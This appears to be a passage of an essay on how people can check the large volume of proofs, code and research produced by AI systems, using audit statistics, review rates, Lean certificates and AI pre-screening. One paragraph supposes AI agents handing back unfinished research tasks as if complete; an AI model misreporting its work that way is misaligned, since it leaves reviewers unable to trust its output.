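One reading would also miss many errors. If 6% of the manuscripts have a major error, the rate MathArena found in papers posted up to July 2026, that would be 43 manuscripts. Reviewers who noticed the error in 30% of those would catch 13 and miss the other 30. The 30% figure comes from medical reviewers. Referees in mathematics may well do better, but nobody has measured their detection rate on papers of this length.

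### What an audit of a sample can show

An organisation that can't read everything can have experts read a random sample of texts. If they read 60 and find nothing wrong, how many texts in the whole collection could still be flawed?

Let q be the share of flawed texts in a large collection, and d the chance that a reviewer notices the flaw in a flawed text. Assume that reviewers never fault a sound one. The chance that a randomly chosen text is flawed and the reviewer notices is then qd, so the chance that a sample of n texts produces no complaint is

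(1 − qd)ⁿ.

If q is large, a clean sample would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95% limit is the value of q at which that luck would happen one time in twenty. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ÷ d.

With 60 texts, 0.05^(1/60) is 0.951, so the numerator is 0.049. If the reviewers catch every flawed text, d is 1 and the limit is about 5%. If they catch 30% of flawed texts, the limit is 0.049 ÷ 0.3, or about 16%. The whole formula is approximately 3 ÷ (n × d).

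| Share of flawed texts that reviewers notice | Limit after 60 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a limit of 5% | Hours, at nine per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 | 531 |
| 90% | 5% | 66 | 594 |
| 60% | 8% | 99 | 891 |
| 30% | 16% | 199 | 1,791 |
| 17% | 29% | 351 | 3,159 |

The last row uses the detection rate of Baxt's reviewers who recommended acceptance. So if experts audited 60 papers and found no problems, the share of flawed papers could still be 5% or nearly 30%, depending on who the experts were and how they read.

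Even if reviewers read all 722 manuscripts and found no flaws, the auditor couldn't rule out eight flawed manuscripts with 95% confidence. Reviewers with a 30% detection rate would miss all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸).

The auditor can measure d by mixing in texts with known errors, without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers notice the errors in 12 of 20 texts, the estimate of d is 60%, but with so few texts the true value could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A cautious auditor would use 36%, which puts the limit after 60 clean reviews at about 14%. The true limit may be even higher, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and reviewers may read more carefully once they have come across a few bad texts.

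The formula assumes that errors in different texts are independent, and the October withdrawals show why that can mislead. Papers on the same problem often share a lemma, so reading 60 papers on 30 problems is less informative than reading one paper on each of 60 problems. An auditor should also read more of the papers that others build on, because a limit on the average error rate is little help in judging any one result, and a mistake in a lemma that 20 papers use does more damage than one in a paper nobody cites.

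### Code and research inside AI companies

AI companies have the same problem with work that never goes to a referee. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, covered by Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers there increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. Both figures measure output, so they don't show how many defects the reviews catch.

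Suppose an engineer contributed 50 lines of code a day in 2024. Forty-five times that is 2,250 lines, which would take more than 11 hours to read at the recommended 200 lines an hour. In four hours a day at that speed, a reviewer would read 800 lines, or 36%. If they found half the defects in those lines, roughly the share Kemerer and Paulk's programmers found, they would catch 18% of all the defects. Reading all 2,250 lines in four hours would require a speed of over 560 lines an hour, faster than the speed at which Cisco's reviewers began reporting fewer defects.

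A big advantage of code over a proof is that people can run it. If a program crashes or gives the wrong answer on a test, engineers know it has a defect, and they can often undo a bad change within minutes. They can also limit their reading to the parts where a mistake would do serious harm. But tests are weakest on problems that appear only when somebody looks for them, such as security flaws, and people reading code miss many of those too, as the experiment with 30 web developers showed.

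Research is harder to test than code. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose the agents hand back every task as if they had finished it. If reviewers noticed 30% of the failures and accepted everything else, 45% of the work they accepted would be wrong, compared with about 10% if they noticed 90% of the failures.

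Many failures must be obvious, as when an agent gives up or its program doesn't run, so the first figure is probably too pessimistic. As agents improve, obvious failures should become rarer, leaving those that look like successes. Reviewers could then detect a smaller share of failures even as the agents get better. The work would still become more reliable overall if the agents' failure rate fell faster than the reviewers' miss rate rose.

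### Does somebody have to understand the proof?

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof convinces people of a theorem only after colleagues have read it, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. They said a long computer verification of a program would get none of this attention, because nobody would want to read it. They thought attention was already scarce, and cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which were ignored.

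There is now good evidence that this social process works on important theorems. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom, while formalising the proof, found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Referees and later readers had missed these errors or not reported them, but the theorem was right.

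But the process is slow and depends on people's interest. The mistakes of Kempe and Voevodsky lasted for years in work that experts read closely, and most of the 722 manuscripts will attract far less interest. A policy of trusting only what people have understood would leave many of them unsettled indefinitely.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument is now somewhat weaker on the question of truth. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, although nobody can yet explain the whole proof. People agreed to trust a short statement and some checking programs, which they did understand.

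Their argument is stronger when it comes to using results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they would do many new things with them, some of practical value. He gives this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy for AI to understand and apply the ideas too. Knowing that AI's theorems are true is enough only if people are content for AI to build on them. If people want to choose what to do with the results, some people must understand them.

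OpenAI moved towards the second view within three weeks. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which OpenAI published on 26 October, called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organising groups to make sense of three new discoveries. Such groups are a good use of scarce experts for three discoveries, but groups of five for 372 problems would have 1,860 places to fill.

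### Can a certificate replace reading?

The best argument for certificates is that they replace a search for errors, which people do badly, with a comparison of two short statements. In August, OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, a reader who wants to check what those proofs establish can read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. Reading the pages at ten minutes each would take about 42 hours, and a referee might still miss an error.

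Certificates can also settle whether a proof is correct after years of inconclusive refereeing. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, which he believed he had fixed, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal verification was complete by 10 November 2026.

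Producing certificates has become much faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. If formalisation keeps getting faster, the backlog of unformalised AI mathematics may shrink without anybody reading the proofs.

For the October release, though, certificates had removed less than half of the reading. If the 300 formalised results correspond to 300 manuscripts, the other 419 would need 3,352 to 4,190 hours. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and several mathematicians told The Verge that the match was inconsistent. Buzzard's later count of 38 mismatches among 290 results suggests that about one certificate in eight doesn't cover the paper's main theorem. At that rate, reviewers would have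 to read another 39 manuscripts.

Readers also need to know who produced a formalisation and who has checked it. In May, Meta released one meant to cover 26 textbooks, and Quanta Magazine describes it as riddled with errors. The file accompanying OpenAI's August results gives their review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI had checked them but people had not yet done so. Reading 12 statements is a small job, but the *Annals* project showed that experts make mistakes at this too.

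None of this helps with most of the research that AI agents do inside companies, because nobody can write a formal statement of "this experiment measured what we wanted to measure".

### AI as a first filter

People are much better at judging a specific objection than at finding one, so it makes sense to let AI reviewers read everything and send people the papers with suspected errors. The measured rates suggest this could save a lot of time. Suppose again that 43 of the 722 manuscripts are flawed, and that an AI reviewer flags 60% of these and 20% of the sound ones. The 60% is close to the lower end of what the strongest systems achieved on subtle planted errors, and the 20% is invented.

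| Plan | Expert hours | Flawed manuscripts found, of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads each manuscript and notices 30% of flaws | 6,498 | 13 |
| Three people read each one, missing flaws independently | 19,494 | 28 |
| People check only the 162 manuscripts that AI flags | 1,458 | Up to 26 |

The filter finds about twice as many flawed manuscripts as one full reading, in less than a quarter of the time. The last row assumes that people recognise every real error the AI points out, which won't always happen. It also allows nine hours for each flagged manuscript, though checking a single objection should usually take much less.

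About 17 of the 560 manuscripts that the AI doesn't flag would be flawed, and nobody would read them. If people audited the unflagged manuscripts by reading 60 at random, and noticed 30% of the flaws in those, they would find no flaws about 58% of the time.

The 60% may also be far too high for text that an AI has written. If OpenAI had already run a capable model over its manuscripts and fixed what it found, the remaining errors would be those that such a model misses. If the AI reviewer's detection rate fell to 20% as a result, it would flag only nine of the 43, fewer than people would find by reading everything. The filter should therefore be a different system from the one that wrote the text, and preferably one that works differently. Skepthical and Claude Code found noticeably different planted errors, which is encouraging, but neither test used papers that an AI had written and already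 checked.

### Who should pay for the checking?

Anyone who can produce a plausible proof in an afternoon has little reason to limit how many they post, because other people have to read them. Signal Desk calls the result unpaid labour on an industrial scale. It also reports that an advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted warned that their profession can't be reduced to decoding what the laboratories produce.

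Leech and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, or $37,000 to $372,000 for all 372. At $100 an hour, having experts read the manuscripts once would cost roughly $578,000 to $722,000. The comparison is more favorable to OpenAI if it includes the failed attempts, because 4,000 attempts at the same price each would have cost $400,000 to $4 million.

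The measured rates give a stronger reason to put the burden on authors. Halving the number of flawed papers submitted halves the number that pass review. Getting the same result from better reviewing would require raising reviewers' detection rate from 30% to 65%, and no training programme has come close to that. Authors, or at least companies with a lot of computing power, have much more room to improve than reviewers do.

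OpenAI has already shown that an author can do more. In its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it supplied a Lean proof for every result and took responsibility for their correctness. In October it published far more papers, most without a formal proof, but promised to add more formalisations as it obtained them. It also said it would fund workshops to help people understand major results.

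Requiring a certificate for every AI-written proof would create its own problems. Lean's library still lacks the definitions that many subjects need, so the rule would hold back correct work in those areas. It would also be harder on a mathematician who used AI for one lemma than on a company that can run many agents for 30 hours. And an author who writes both the formal statement and the proof may carry the same misunderstanding into both. It would be better for the author to supply the proof, which takes more work, and for somebody else to write or approve the statement.

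When no certificate is possible, authors can still say which steps they haven't checked. They now have little reason to, because admitting a gap makes a paper look weaker, and the gap might never be found otherwise. First Proof penalises wrong proofs presented as complete, which is one way to change this. A journal could similarly limit how many unformalised papers it takes from an author whose last few turned out to be wrong.
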